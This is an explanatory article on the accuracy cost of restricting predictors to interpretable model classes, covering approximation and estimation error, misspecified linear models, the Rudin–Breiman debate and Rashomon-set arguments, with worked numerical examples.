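# The accuracy cost of restricting a predictor to an interpretable model class

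## What does it mean to restrict a predictor to an interpretable model class?

An interpretable model class is a set of prediction rules that a person can read, such as short linear formulas, point scores, small decision trees or sums of one-variable curves. Restricting a predictor to such a class means requiring the learning method to choose a rule from that set, even when a larger, less readable model would fit the data better. Credit scorers and physicians have long used models of this kind. The restriction may reduce accuracy, and statisticians and computer scientists have disagreed for a quarter of a century about how often that loss is unavoidable.

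### Prediction, error and model classes

Suppose a lender has records of 10,000 past loans. Each record holds two inputs, the borrower's debt ratio and the number of late payments in the previous year, and one outcome, whether the borrower defaulted. A learning method takes these records (the training data) and produces a function that turns a new applicant's inputs into a prediction. Performance on the old loans is a poor measure of the method, since it could memorise them. Grote and Buchholz's *Shaking up the dogma* defines predictive accuracy as the average loss on cases outside the training data, where the loss measures the distance between a prediction and the true value.

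Suppose that 15% of applicants with a debt ratio of 40% and two late payments default. Code default as 1 and repayment as 0. The regression function, written m(x) = E[Y | X = x], gives the average outcome for each combination of inputs, so its value here is 0.15. If the loss is the squared difference between prediction and outcome, 0.15 is also the best possible prediction for this group. Its average squared error is 0.1275, whereas predicting 0 or 0.30 gives an error of 0.15. The remaining 0.1275 is noise, because two people with identical inputs can behave differently.

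A lender often needs a yes-or-no answer, for which the natural measure is the misclassification rate, the probability that the predicted label differs from the true one. This rate can mislead when one outcome is rare. If 5% of borrowers default, a rule that approves everybody is wrong only 5% of the time but is useless. Many studies therefore report the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen defaulter gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. Random scores would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. Because the AUC depends only on the ranking, halving every score leaves it unchanged, even though the predicted risks would then be badly wrong.

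The model class is the set of functions from which the method may choose. If the lender insists on a formula of the form

risk = a + b × (debt ratio) + c × (late payments),

then the class consists of every function that some choice of a, b and c can produce. Perhaps default risk really climbs only when both inputs are high. No values of a, b and c reproduce that pattern, so the model is misspecified: the class does not contain the regression function. Even the best formula in the class then has some excess error over the best possible predictor, its approximation error, and a million further loans would not remove it. A separate part, the estimation error, arises because the lender has only a finite sample from which to fit the three numbers. This part does shrink with more data. The accuracy cost of interpretability is the error of the best interpretable model that the lender can train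 minus the error of the best unrestricted model that the same data allow.

### What the transparent classes look like on the page

The formula above is a linear model, and it is sparse if only a few of the available inputs have non-zero weights. For yes-or-no outcomes, analysts usually pass the sum through an S-shaped curve that keeps the result between 0 and 1, which gives logistic regression. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) reports that FICO, the American credit-scoring company, trains its credit models using logistic regression and cites interpretability as a reason. The models' inputs include the debt ratio, the number of late payments and the average age of a person's accounts, each divided into ranges.

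A scoring system allows only whole-number weights, so that a reader can do the sum in their head. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives one for the risk that a released prisoner is arrested again within three years. Four of its five lines add a point each, for instance for being between 18 and 24 at release, and the fifth subtracts a point for being 40 or older. A table converts the total into a probability, such as 11.9% for a total of −1, 50% for 1, and 95.3% for 4. Physicians have developed hundreds of such scores, mostly by hand.

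Rule lists replace arithmetic with conditions that the reader checks from the top. Rudin's example, for arrest within two years, fits in four lines:

- If the person is 18 to 20 and male, predict arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person has more than three priors, predict arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

In a decision tree, each fork is a question, such as "more than two late payments?", and each path ends in a prediction. A reader who wants to know why an applicant was refused only has to follow one path.

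A generalized additive model (GAM) has a curve for each input, which can be shown as a chart. For a loan applicant, the prediction is the sum of the curves' heights at that applicant's values. A GAM can improve greatly on a linear formula. Rudin (2025) points out in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* that a linear model's score must change by the same amount with each year of age, whereas the risk of reoffending should fall with age and then level off. A GAM can represent that pattern. The explainable boosting machine (EBM) is a GAM whose curves come from boosted decision trees, often with a few added terms for pairs of inputs, which are shown as heat maps. A lender could use one of these terms to model the combined effect of high debt and many late payments. EBMs can still be hard to read in full, since a table with 40 inputs yields 40 charts in addition to any heat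 maps.

The list of interpretable model classes is loosely defined. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) tested sixteen methods as interpretable models in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*. Besides the families above, they included symbolic regression, which searches the space of mathematical expressions for a formula that fits, and k-nearest neighbours, which predicts from the most similar past cases without a formula.

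### Black boxes and explanations after the fact

Interpretable model classes exclude models that are too large or too entangled for a person to follow from input to prediction. Gradient-boosted trees are the classic example for tabular data. The method adds up hundreds of small trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. A person can read a single tree but can't follow the sum of hundreds. Neural networks are another example, since they pass the inputs through layers of weighted sums with thousands to billions of weights.

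Tabular foundation models are the newest kind. Developers pretrain a network on many tables, often synthetic. The lender then gives the network its past loans together with the new applicant, and the network returns a prediction in one pass, without being fitted to the lender's data. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) describes a version with 220 million parameters that accepts up to a million rows. It ranks first among 89 methods on TabArena, a standard benchmark for tabular prediction. Such models have replaced boosted trees as the strongest predictors on benchmarks of this type, though tuned ensembles of ordinary neural networks still lead on very large tables and on some data where the test cases come from later dates or unfamiliar groups. The accuracy cost is measured against the best unrestricted model, so a gap measured against the boosted trees of 2018 may understate the gap today.

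Rudin also uses the term "black box" for models that are secret. Her example is COMPAS, a commercial risk score used in American courts, whose documentation suggests that people could read the model if its owner published it. This secrecy is unrelated to the model class, and a change of contract would end it.

A lender that uses a black-box model can still give reasons for its decisions. After training, it can use a separate method to analyse the model's behaviour and find, for example, that late payments raised an applicant's score the most. Lipton calls this post hoc interpretability and distinguishes it from transparency, which concerns how the model itself works. A scoring system's computation is its own explanation, whereas a post hoc explanation is separate from the model's computation and generally approximates it. Rudin's objection to relying on post hoc explanations in high-stakes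 decisions starts from this difference.

### Simple to read, hard to train

The restriction applies to the model that makes the predictions. It places no limit on the work that goes into finding that model. Rudin's four-line rule list looks like something a parole officer might jot down, but it is the output of an algorithm called CORELS, which searches for the rule list that minimises

(share of training cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules).

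The constant λ sets the penalty for each rule in the list. At λ = 0.01, adding a rule is worthwhile only if it cuts the training error by at least one percentage point. There are far too many possible lists to try one by one, so CORELS uses theorems to rule out whole regions of the search space at once. On the Florida data used in the example, it found the provably best list in under a minute. The five-line scoring system was found by a similarly hard search over whole-number weights. An EBM uses boosted trees during fitting, but the reader sees the finished model as a set of curves.

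Finding a simple model can take more computation than finding a complex one. Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, give a case in which finding a short logical formula that fits the data is computationally intractable, while finding a longer one is feasible.

Training may also involve other models. The lender could first fit a large network, use its output to build better training targets for a scoring system, and then discard the network. The models used only in training form the first stage, and the deployed model is the final stage. The deployed model still comes from the simple class, however elaborate the first stage is, so its expected error cannot be lower than that of the best member of that class.

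### No agreed definition

Restricting a predictor to interpretable models requires a way to tell which models are interpretable, and the field has no settled test. Lipton observed in 2016 that the term had no formal technical meaning, and he separated several things that people meant by it. A model is simulatable if a person can work through every step from inputs to prediction in reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, weight and calculation has an intuitive meaning by itself. Algorithmic transparency is a property of the training procedure, such as provably reaching a unique solution. Billa and colleagues use the same scheme to sort their sixteen methods, classing trees as simulatable, linear models and EBMs as decomposable, and k-nearest neighbours as algorithmically transparent.

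A model's size matters more than its class for the first of these criteria. Lipton concluded that a linear model with many inputs, or a very deep tree, could be less transparent than a compact neural network. Readable weights can also be misleading. For example, the weight on vaccination in a model of flu risk can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age and immune deficiency.

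Whether a model is interpretable also depends on its audience and purpose. A loan officer, a regulator and a refused applicant need different things from a model, and a chart of log-odds will help only one or two of them. *(Un)reasonable Allure of Ante-hoc Interpretability for High-stakes Domains* (2023), a paper on models designed to be readable, holds that transparency is necessary but insufficient for comprehensibility. Rudin likewise treats interpretability as specific to a domain, and considers sparsity a useful measure of it for tabular data because people can handle only about seven items at once.

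Dziugaite and colleagues develop their theory without defining interpretability, by assuming that for a given task and audience someone can judge each model in a large class H as interpretable or not. The models judged interpretable form a subset H_I, and requiring interpretability means learning from H_I instead of H. This yes-or-no judgment simplifies what is clearly a matter of degree, but it shows that the accuracy cost depends on where the judge draws the line. A four-line rule list and an EBM with 40 curves may both be judged interpretable, but there is no reason to expect them to lose the same amount of accuracy.

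### The claim of a trade-off and its denial

Leo Breiman made the best-known early statement of the trade-off. He was a Berkeley statistician who had helped invent CART, a standard decision-tree algorithm, and the random forest, which takes a vote among many randomised trees. In *Statistical Modeling*, Breiman (2001) divided statisticians into two cultures. By his estimate, 98% assumed a simple model of how nature produced the data and then fitted its parameters, while the other 2% treated the mechanism as unknown and judged any algorithm by its predictions on new cases. He sided with the minority and held that accuracy and simplicity "are in conflict" in prediction.

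Breiman gave trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction, and gave forests an F and an A+. He had seen how readable a tree could be when he showed a large one about delays in criminal trials to a meeting of Colorado judges, and one of them at once recognised a district that the judge had long suspected of dawdling. For the prediction grades, Breiman compared CART trees with forests on ten data sets, and the forest had the lower error on every one. The margin varied widely. The error fell from 12.4% to 3.4% in recognising printed letters, but only from 25.3% to 24.2% in predicting diabetes.

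Fifteen years later the claim had become a premise of research funding. DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), a call for proposals from the American military's research agency, asserted an "inherent tension" between predictive accuracy and explainability, with deep learning at one end and decision trees at the other. The programme's chart, which places families of methods along a downward slope of accuracy against explainability, became a common illustration of the idea. The chart contains no measurements, and Gunning and Aha introduced it in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* as a "notional graph".

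Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, used that chart as her main example when she called it a myth that the trade-off is necessary. She objected that its axes have no units and that it invites readers to compare a tree algorithm from 1984 with a neural network from 2018. Her own claim is narrower than the word "myth" suggests. She wrote that, for structured data with meaningful inputs, complex and simple classifiers often show no significant difference in performance once the analyst has prepared the data well. In her work on failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms she tried differed by at most 1% on a fixed data set, and the larger gains came when her team could read a model, spot mistakes in the data and correct them. An accuracy cost measured on the same data for both models doesn't include those gains, so they could be real and the interpretable model could still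 be less accurate on that data. She added that she had never found a high-stakes problem that required a black box, but this is one researcher's experience and can't replace a survey.

In her 2025 reply to Breiman, Rudin attributes much of the disagreement to the meaning of "simple". She takes Breiman's simple models to mean linear formulas and CART trees. CART chooses its splits one at a time by rules of thumb and never optimises the tree as a whole, so the B he gave trees for prediction applies to one algorithm from the 1980s and doesn't show how well the best small tree might predict. Rudin also argues that noisy problems tend to have many different models of nearly equal accuracy, some of them probably simple. She does not extend this argument to images and language, where the label is seldom in doubt and very large networks dominate.

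## What does a simple model estimate when the truth lies outside its class?

As the data grow, a straight line fitted to a curved relation converges to the line that is closest on average to the true regression function. The remaining distance between the two is the approximation error. A short algebraic argument proves this for any model class, and it also helps show which cases the error affects and what the fitted weights mean.

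### The closest member of the class

Let m be the regression function and h any other prediction rule. The error of h on a single case splits into two parts:

Y − h(X) = [Y − m(X)] + [m(X) − h(X)].

The first bracket is noise, and the second is the gap between the regression function and the rule. Squaring the sum gives the two squares plus twice the product of the brackets. Among cases with identical inputs the second bracket is a constant, and the first averages zero because m is by definition the average outcome there. The product therefore averages zero too, which leaves

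E[(Y − h)²] = E[(Y − m)²] + E[(m − h)²].

For the loan applicants with a 15% default rate, predicting 0.30 gives a mean squared error of 0.15. Noise contributes 0.1275 of this, and the squared gap between 0.15 and 0.30 contributes the other 0.0225.

Only the second term depends on h. Least squares picks the member of the class with the smallest average squared error on the training data, and with enough data that average approaches the left side of the identity. Least squares therefore converges to the member that minimises E[(m − h)²], even though nobody observes m. Statisticians call this member the projection of m onto the class. *Using Least Squares to Approximate Unknown Regression Functions* (White, 1980) gave an early account of regression in these terms, and Newey (2007) derives the same result for linear models in lecture notes at MIT.

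Logistic regression maximises a likelihood, so it measures closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the modelled and the true probabilities instead of by squared error, but the conclusion is the same. Berk, Buja and colleagues (2018) note in *Assumption Lean Regression* that the gap between the true probability and the best logistic approximation does not vanish as the sample grows.

### A line fitted to a curve

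Suppose a single input X follows the standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and variance 1. The regression function is m(x) = x + 0.5x², and outcomes scatter around it with a noise variance of 1. The slope of the best line is the covariance of X and m(X) divided by the variance of X. The x term contributes 1 to that covariance, and the squared term contributes nothing because the distribution is symmetric around 0, so the slope is 1. The line's average prediction must also equal the average outcome, 0.5, so the best line is 0.5 + x.

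The gap between the curve and this line is 0.5(x² − 1). Since X² has a variance of 2, the approximation error, which is the average squared gap, is 0.25 × 2 = 0.5. The outcome has a total variance of 2.5, made up of 1 from the x term, 0.5 from the squared term and 1 from noise. The regression function explains 1.5 of this, or 60%, while the best line explains 40%. A GAM has no approximation error here because its one curve can take the shape of m.

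The loss also depends on how widely the inputs vary. With a standard deviation of 0.5 instead of 1, the approximation error in this example would be 0.03, and with a standard deviation of 2 it would be 8. More generally, Buja, Berk and colleagues (2014) explain in *Models as Approximations, Part I* that a line can look correct at any realistic sample size over a narrow range of inputs but be grossly wrong over a wide one.

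### The same curve in a new population

If the mean of X moves from 0 to 1 while m stays the same, more cases lie where the curve is steep. The best line becomes 2x, so its slope doubles even though the relation between input and outcome has not changed.

| | Mean of X is 0 | Mean of X is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Best line | 0.5 + x | 2x |
| Excess error of that population's best line | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Excess error of the line 0.5 + x | 0.5 | 1.75 |
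| Variance explained by the line 0.5 + x | 40% | 50% |
| Variance explained by m | 60% | 82% |

An analyst who trains in the first population and deploys in the second uses the line 0.5 + x when the best line is 2x. The excess error rises from 0.5 to 1.75, and the predictions are too low by 0.5 on average. The share of variance explained would not reveal the problem, because it rises from 40% to 50%. Outcomes vary more in the new population, and even a poor line explains some of the extra variation.

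Buja and colleagues state that, among populations with the same regression function, the coefficients of the best linear model depend on the distribution of the inputs if and only if that function is nonlinear. The sequel, *Models as Approximations II* (2016), extends this result to other kinds of regression, where the best parameters for a wrong functional form also depend on where the inputs fall. A hospital that imports a risk score from a hospital with younger patients may therefore need new weights, even if age affects risk in the same way at both. Berk and colleagues likewise conclude that the fitted model gives the best linear prediction for future cases only if those cases come from the same joint distribution as the training data.

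A model class that contains m avoids this problem in principle, since the same function is then best in every population. In practice, a flexible learner has to estimate m from the cases it has. Only 2.3% of cases in the first population have X above 2, compared with 16% in the second, so a flexible model trained on the first would also be least certain in a region that is more common in the second. *Wrong Model, Right Uncertainty* (2025), which concerns spatial data, accounts for the change of population by defining its target coefficients as those that best approximate the truth at the locations of interest, which may differ from the training locations.

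A difference in inputs can also look like a difference in behaviour. Berk and colleagues imagine an industry in which the same curve relates income to education for men and women, but the two groups have different levels of education. An analyst who fits straight lines will find a different slope for each sex and may conclude that employers reward education differently. Two studies can disagree for the same reason, even if each correctly estimates the best line for its own population.

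### What each class can miss

The truth can lie outside a class because of curvature or because of interaction, where the effect of one input depends on the value of another. A model that adds up a separate curve for each input can't represent an interaction, however flexible the curves are. Suppose two independent inputs, x₁ and x₂, each equal +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the outcome is their product, x₁x₂, with no noise. The outcome is +1 when the inputs agree and −1 when they differ. Knowing only x₁ doesn't help predict the outcome, which is still +1 half the time, and the same is true of x₂.

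An additive model predicts a(x₁) + b(x₂) for some functions a and b. Because the outcome is uncorrelated with every function of a single input, the model's average squared error is 1 plus the average square of its predictions. The best additive model therefore predicts zero everywhere and explains none of the variance, even though the inputs completely determine the outcome. Adding the term x₁x₂ to the model brings the error to zero.

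Three of the transparent classes can therefore be ordered by what they can miss. A linear model can miss curvature and interactions, a GAM can miss only interactions, and a GAM with a term for every pair of inputs can miss only patterns that involve three or more inputs at once. An example of such a pattern is the product of three ±1 inputs, for which every curve and every pair term in the best model is again zero. Each class contains the one before it, so the approximation error can only fall or stay the same along the sequence, although with few data the extra flexibility may raise estimation error by more than it lowers approximation error. An EBM that includes only ten of the 780 pairs in a table with 40 inputs may also leave out a pair that matters.

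Trees do not fit into this order. A tree with four leaves reproduces x₁x₂ exactly, but it can only approximate a sloping line with a step function. CART chooses one split at a time, so it might not find the four-leaf tree, because a first split on either variable does not reduce the error.

*A Semiparametric Approach to Interpretable Machine Learning* (Sani, Nabi and colleagues, 2020) measures the difference in a simulation with 50 data sets of 2,000 cases each. In one setting, the outcome was a linear formula in two inputs, plus the squares of two weighted sums of six other inputs, plus noise with a standard deviation of 1. The best possible root mean squared error on test data was therefore 1. The error was 6.06 for a linear model, 5.03 for a GAM, and 1.72 for a model that added an unrestricted function of a few weighted sums to a linear part.

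The first two figures are almost entirely approximation error. Squaring a weighted sum produces squares of single inputs, which a GAM can represent, and products of pairs, which it can't. If the two weighted sums are uncorrelated, the squares contribute a variance of 12 and the products 24. The best linear model should then have an error of √37, or 6.1, and the best GAM an error of √25, or 5. A GAM with pair terms could represent this outcome exactly. The gaps were much smaller when the simulated outcome depended on a ratio built from the same weighted sums, with errors of 1.44 for the linear model, 1.39 for the GAM and 1.13 for the more flexible model.

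How much an interaction adds to an additive model's error also depends on how the inputs are distributed. If x₁ and x₂ agree in 90% of cases instead of half, the best additive model predicts 0.8 in every case and its error drops from 1 to 0.36. It still predicts 0.8 when the inputs differ, although the outcome is then −1.

### Small average errors and large local ones

Approximation error is an average over the whole population, and a line can fit most cases well while doing badly on a few. In the quadratic example, the line is exact at x = 1 and x = −1, but it is too high by 0.5 at x = 0, too low by 1.5 at x = 2, and too low by 4 at x = 3. The 4.6% of cases more than two standard deviations from the mean account for 59% of the approximation error. Simple checks on the whole sample will not detect this. Berk and colleagues emphasise that, in the population, the gaps between the regression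 function m and the best line average zero and are uncorrelated with the input, whatever the shape of m.

The excess error can also fall mostly on one group of people. Suppose that the outcome rises with x for 90% of a population, m(x) = x, and falls with it for the other 10%, m(x) = −x, where x is standard normal in both groups. The best additive model predicts 0.8x for everybody. Including group membership as an input doesn't help, because an additive model can only shift a group's predictions up or down, not change their slope. The excess error is 0.04 for the majority and 3.24 for the minority, with an average of 0.36. The model does worse for the minority than predicting zero, which would have an excess error of 1. Adding a term for the product of x and group membership removes the excess error, but an analyst who looks only at the average has little reason to search for such a term.

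With one input, a plot of the residuals (outcomes minus predictions) would reveal the curve. Diagnosis is harder with many inputs. Buja and colleagues cite theoretical results implying that the residuals then tend to be distributed as the model assumes, whatever the true errors are like. They still regard diagnostics as mandatory, but residuals that fit the model's assumptions are weak evidence that the class contains the truth. Measuring the error separately for the groups and input ranges that matter is a more direct check.

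Repeating a study does not help much either. Vowels (2020), in *Misspecification and Unreliable Interpretations in Psychology and Social Science*, argues that replications and larger samples may only reinforce a conclusion drawn from the wrong functional form. By the identity, a second sample from the same population leads to the same best line. A replication in a population with different inputs is more informative, since the slope should change. Vowels mentions such a case, in which the sign of a coefficient depended on where a series of periodic measurements began and ended.

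### What the coefficients mean

A linear model's coefficient has its textbook meaning, the average difference in the outcome for a one-unit difference in one input with all other inputs held fixed, only if the regression function is linear. This matters because people who use a linear model for its transparency usually read its weights as facts about the world. In the quadratic example, a one-unit increase in x has a different effect at every starting point. Below x = −1, where 16% of the population lies, a small increase in x lowers the expected outcome even though the fitted line slopes upwards.

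Buja and colleagues offer a replacement that survives misspecification. Draw two cases at random, (X, Y) and (X′, Y′), and compute the slope of the line through them. The least-squares slope is a weighted average of these pairwise slopes:

β = E[ w × (Y − Y′)/(X − X′) ], where w = (X − X′)² / E[(X − X′)²].

Pairs that lie far apart on the input get more weight. For the curve x + 0.5x², the slope between two points x and x′ is 1 + 0.5(x + x′). This slope averages 1 when X has mean 0 and 2 when X has mean 1, which explains the doubled slope. With several inputs, the same formula applies after the analyst subtracts from each input the part that the others predict linearly.

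Their example is a regression of homelessness on the features of 505 census tracts in Los Angeles, where the coefficient on vacant property is 4.6. Between tracts that differ in vacancy, the number of homeless people differs by a weighted average of 4 to 5 per percentage point of vacancy, after linear adjustment for the other inputs. This wording is clumsier than the textbook sentence, but it describes differences between actual tracts. Because the coefficient is an average, it can be zero even when the input determines the outcome. For example, if the outcome is X² and X is symmetric around zero, the positive and negative slopes cancel.

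Some statisticians doubt that this quantity is worth estimating. Buja and colleagues quote David Freedman, who asked why anyone should care about "the variance of an estimator for the wrong parameter". They answer that the parameter isn't wrong and only needs a useful interpretation. This seems right for prediction, since a user restricted to lines should want the best line. Freedman's objection is stronger when readers interpret the weights as causal effects. Newey warns in his notes that least-squares coefficients do not give the effect of changing an input, because they depend on how the inputs are distributed.

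Randomised experiments are an exception because, as Berk and colleagues point out, the coefficient on a randomly assigned treatment matches the average treatment effect even if the rest of the linear formula is badly wrong. *Misspecified regressions with mixed regressors* (2026) takes up Freedman's question for regressions commonly used in causal inference and works out which causal quantities, if any, their coefficients identify. For observational data, Berk and colleagues add that a best approximation is not enough for a causal reading, which requires a correct model of either the outcome or the chance of treatment.

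A simulation by Vowels shows that a causal interpretation of a model can be wrong even when its functional form is right. He generated 5,000 cases from a chain of linear equations in which raising one variable by a unit raises the outcome by 2. Regressing the outcome on that variable alone gave a coefficient of 1.28, because a third variable affects both. The true regression function for that single input is exactly linear, so the model has no approximation error as a predictor, but its coefficient understates the effect of intervening on the variable.

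### Uncertainty around a best approximation

The usual formula for standard errors, which measure how much a coefficient would vary from sample to sample, assumes that the truth is linear and the noise has constant variance. The formula can be wrong when the truth is curved, because the fitted line then depends on which inputs are in the sample, even if there is no noise. The sandwich estimator, described in White's 1980 article, uses each case's squared residual in place of one common variance. In large samples, it gives correct standard errors for the coefficients of the best line, whether or not the truth is linear.

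Correcting the standard error can change a conclusion. Berk and colleagues modelled the number of charges filed against 10,000 arrested people. The coefficient on age at first charge was 0.0028, which was highly significant with the usual standard error of 0.0009 but indistinguishable from zero with the sandwich standard error of 0.0021.

Teng and Yuan (2020), in *Inject Machine Learning into Significance Test for Misspecified Linear Models*, simulated how the usual significance test performs when a line is fitted to a curve. The input was uniform between 0 and 1 and the outcome was its square, without noise, so the best line is −1/6 + x. They drew 1,000 data sets, tested in each whether the slope differed from its true value of 1, and repeated this six times. A test at the 5% level should reject the true value in 5% of runs, but ordinary regression rejected it in 12.6%. Their own estimator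 first fits a machine-learning model, then takes the best line through that model's predictions and corrects it on held-out data. It rejected the true value in 7.2% of runs.

This example produces too many false rejections even though the line explains 94% of the variance, so a close fit does not guarantee sound inference. The excess is about what Buja and colleagues' theory implies. By their formula, the estimated slope varies 1.25 times as much as the usual standard error indicates, which corresponds to a rejection rate of about 12%. The sandwich estimator would correct this in large samples. Teng and Yuan did not include it in their comparison of error rates, so their result is evidence against the usual standard errors but does not show whether the machine-learning step is needed.

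Recent work estimates the same target in harder settings. In *Selective Inference in Growth Curve Models* (2026), an algorithm first selects which inputs enter a linear model, and the coefficients then describe the best approximation using those inputs, whether or not a true short formula exists. *Assumption-lean Inference for Network-linked Data* (2025) does something similar for people connected in a network. Zhang, Ye and Li (2026), in *Bias-Aware External-Model-Assisted Inference in High-Dimensional Regression*, combine a small labelled sample with predictions from an outside model of unknown quality. They prove that their confidence intervals remain valid for the best linear approximation when the truth is not linear. If the outside model is poor, the intervals are wider but still valid.

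Hector (2026), in *How useful is a wrong model?*, asks how much weight to give a misspecified line when estimating the expected outcome of each case in the sample. Her estimator is a weighted average of the case's observed outcome, which is noisy but unbiased, and the line's prediction, which is stable but biased. The best weights depend on the ratio of the noise variance to the average squared gap between truth and line. In the quadratic example this ratio is 1/0.5 = 2, so the line gets two thirds of the weight. In a large sample the average squared error is then 0.33, against 0.5 for the line alone and 1 for the observations alone. By this measure a wrong model always has some value, and more when outcomes are noisier. However, the estimator requires the case's own outcome, so it cannot improve a prediction for a new applicant, whose outcome is unknown.

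## When does the restriction cost accuracy, and when is it free?

The best model in a small class is usually worse than the best model in a large one, but a learning method needs fewer examples to get close to the best model in the small class. Restricting a predictor to interpretable models can therefore lower accuracy, raise it or leave it unchanged. With the few hundred or few thousand records that many analysts have, the restriction can raise accuracy because it reduces estimation error more than it increases approximation error.

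### Two errors that move in opposite directions

Dziugaite and colleagues worked out this balance for yes-or-no predictions. Their learner picks the model with the fewest mistakes on the training data, either from the full class H or from the subset H_I that a judge accepts as interpretable. In both cases,

error of the chosen model = lowest error in the class + estimation error.

Since H contains H_I, the restriction cannot reduce the lowest possible error. If the best model in H is wrong on 10% of cases and the best interpretable model is wrong on 12%, the restriction raises the lowest possible error by two percentage points, not counting estimation error.

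Estimation error arises because luck in the sample can make a mediocre model look like the best one. A model's gap is the difference between its error rate on the training data and its error rate in the population. The chosen model does at least as well on the training data as the model with the lowest population error, so its own population error can exceed that minimum by at most twice the largest gap in the class. Removing models from the class can't increase the largest gap, so this upper bound on the estimation error falls or stays the same. The largest gap is roughly proportional to √(V/n), where n is the number of examples and V is the VC dimension, the largest number of cases that the class can label in every possible way. For straight-line boundaries between two groups of points on a plane, V is 3.

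If n is far larger than the VC dimension of H, both estimation errors are close to zero, so the restriction reduces accuracy only by the amount it adds to the lowest achievable error, which may be nothing. With less data, the interpretable model can be more accurate. If the estimation error in the example above is five percentage points for H and one for H_I, the interpretable model is wrong on 13% of cases and the unrestricted model on 15%.

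However, the restriction is only certain to lower the bound on estimation error, and the error itself can rise. Dziugaite and colleagues point out that when the best model in H makes almost no mistakes, its estimation error may shrink in proportion to V/n instead of √(V/n). With 100,000 examples and a VC dimension of 1,000 for H and 20 for H_I, the faster rate gives 0.01 for H and the slower rate gives 0.014 for H_I, ignoring constants. A large class that fits the problem almost perfectly can therefore have lower error of both kinds.

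The analysis assumes that the examples are independent draws from one population, that the learner finds the exact minimum, and that the judge's verdict on each model does not depend on the training sample. The judge may use knowledge of the task or a separate set of data. But if an analyst fits twenty models and rejects those whose weights look odd, H_I depends on the training sample and the bounds no longer apply. Dziugaite and colleagues leave that case as an open problem. Their results hold for any subset of H, interpretable or not, so they show that the restriction can reduce accuracy, improve it or leave it unchanged, but not which outcome is most common.

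### Where the line and the flexible model cross

For example, if the true curve is m(x) = x + 0.5x², with a standard normal input and a noise variance of 1, the best line has an approximation error of 0.5, and fitting it to n examples adds an estimation error of about 5/n. If the truth were a line, the estimation error would be only 2/n. It is larger for the curve because the outcomes scatter more widely around the best line than around the curve itself, especially at extreme values of x, which have the most influence on the slope.

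Suppose that the alternative is a least-squares model with 50 parameters whose class contains m. It has no approximation error, and its estimation error is about 50/n. The line predicts better as long as

0.5 + 5/n < 50/n,

which holds below 90 examples. If the curve is gentler, with a coefficient of 0.1 on x² instead of 0.5, the line's excess error is about 0.02 + 2.1/n and it keeps its lead up to about 2,400 examples.

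| Examples | Excess error of the 50-parameter model | Excess error of the line, coefficient 0.5 | Excess error of the line, coefficient 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.25 | 0.525 | 0.031 |
| 1,000 | 0.05 | 0.505 | 0.022 |
| 10,000 | 0.005 | 0.5005 | 0.020 |

These leading-order approximations are poor unless n is much larger than the number of parameters. If the flexible model's 50 inputs were independent normal variables, its exact estimation error would be 50/(n − 51). At 90 examples that is 1.28 instead of 0.56, and the crossing would move to about 145 examples. For the gentler curve, it would move only to about 2,450. Most flexible learners, however, shrink or prune their fits, so they lose less to estimation than plain least squares does and overtake the line with fewer examples.

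With more noise, the line stays more accurate than the flexible model up to a larger sample size. With a noise variance of 10 and the original coefficient of 0.5, the flexible model's estimation error is about 500/n and the line's excess error is about 0.5 + 23/n, so the line is more accurate below about 950 examples.

The choice of simple class matters as much as the sample size. Quadratics of the form a + bx + cx² are still short enough to read, and m is one of them. A fitted quadratic has an excess error of about 3/n, lower than both the line and the 50-parameter model at every sample size in the table. The restriction therefore improves accuracy when the analyst guesses the right short form.

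### The argument from many good models

Rudin argued in 2018 that real problems often have a readable model close in accuracy to the best one, because a larger and more varied collection of nearly equally accurate models is more likely to include a readable one. Breiman had already named the existence of many good models for the same problem the Rashomon effect.

*A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes* (Semenova, Rudin and Parr, 2019) formalizes the argument as theorems. It defines the Rashomon set of a class as all models in the class whose training error is within a margin θ of the lowest. The Rashomon ratio is the share of the class in this set. If 1,000 models in a class of 100,000 have a training error within one percentage point of the lowest, the ratio at θ = 0.01 is 1%.

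Semenova, Rudin and Parr's basic guarantee assumes that at least one model in the simple class has a true error within γ of the best model in the complex class. With high probability, the lowest training error in the simple class then exceeds the best true error in the complex class by at most γ plus a sampling term. With 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, the sampling term is 1.2 percentage points. A low training error is also a fairly reliable guide to performance on new cases when the class is small. But the assumption concerns true errors, and they acknowledge that nobody can verify it in practice.

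To connect the assumption to the size of the Rashomon set, the paper treats the simple class as a random sample from the complex one. If 1% of 100,000 complex models are good, a sample of 526 is enough for the guarantee to hold with 99% probability. If only 0.1% are good, the sample must contain 5,156. As the paper concedes, small trees and short rule lists are not random samples. They may all lie far from the good models. For example, when the outcome is the product of two independent ±1 inputs, no additive model does better than predicting zero, even if many complex models fit well.

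A more realistic theorem replaces random sampling with a covering condition. The loss must change smoothly as predictions change, and every good complex model must have a simple model within some distance δ. If the Rashomon set is wide enough to hold several separate balls of radius δ, it contains at least one simple model for each ball. This result depends largely on the covering condition, because if δ is small, the best complex model has a simple neighbour with nearly the same loss even when the Rashomon set is tiny. A larger set contains more simple models and allows a coarser covering.

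Membership of the Rashomon set also limits the loss of accuracy but doesn't eliminate it. *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (2025) proves, under its assumptions about the class, that in large samples the average model in the set has almost as much error as the margin allows. If an analyst widens the margin from one point to three to find a readable model, a typical member of the larger set will be about three points worse than the best possible classifier. A search that minimises error among the readable members may do better than this average.

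### Why noisy outcomes favour simple models

Under squared error, noise adds the same amount to every model's error, so it does not reduce the approximation error of a simple class. Noise helps simple models mainly because samples are finite.

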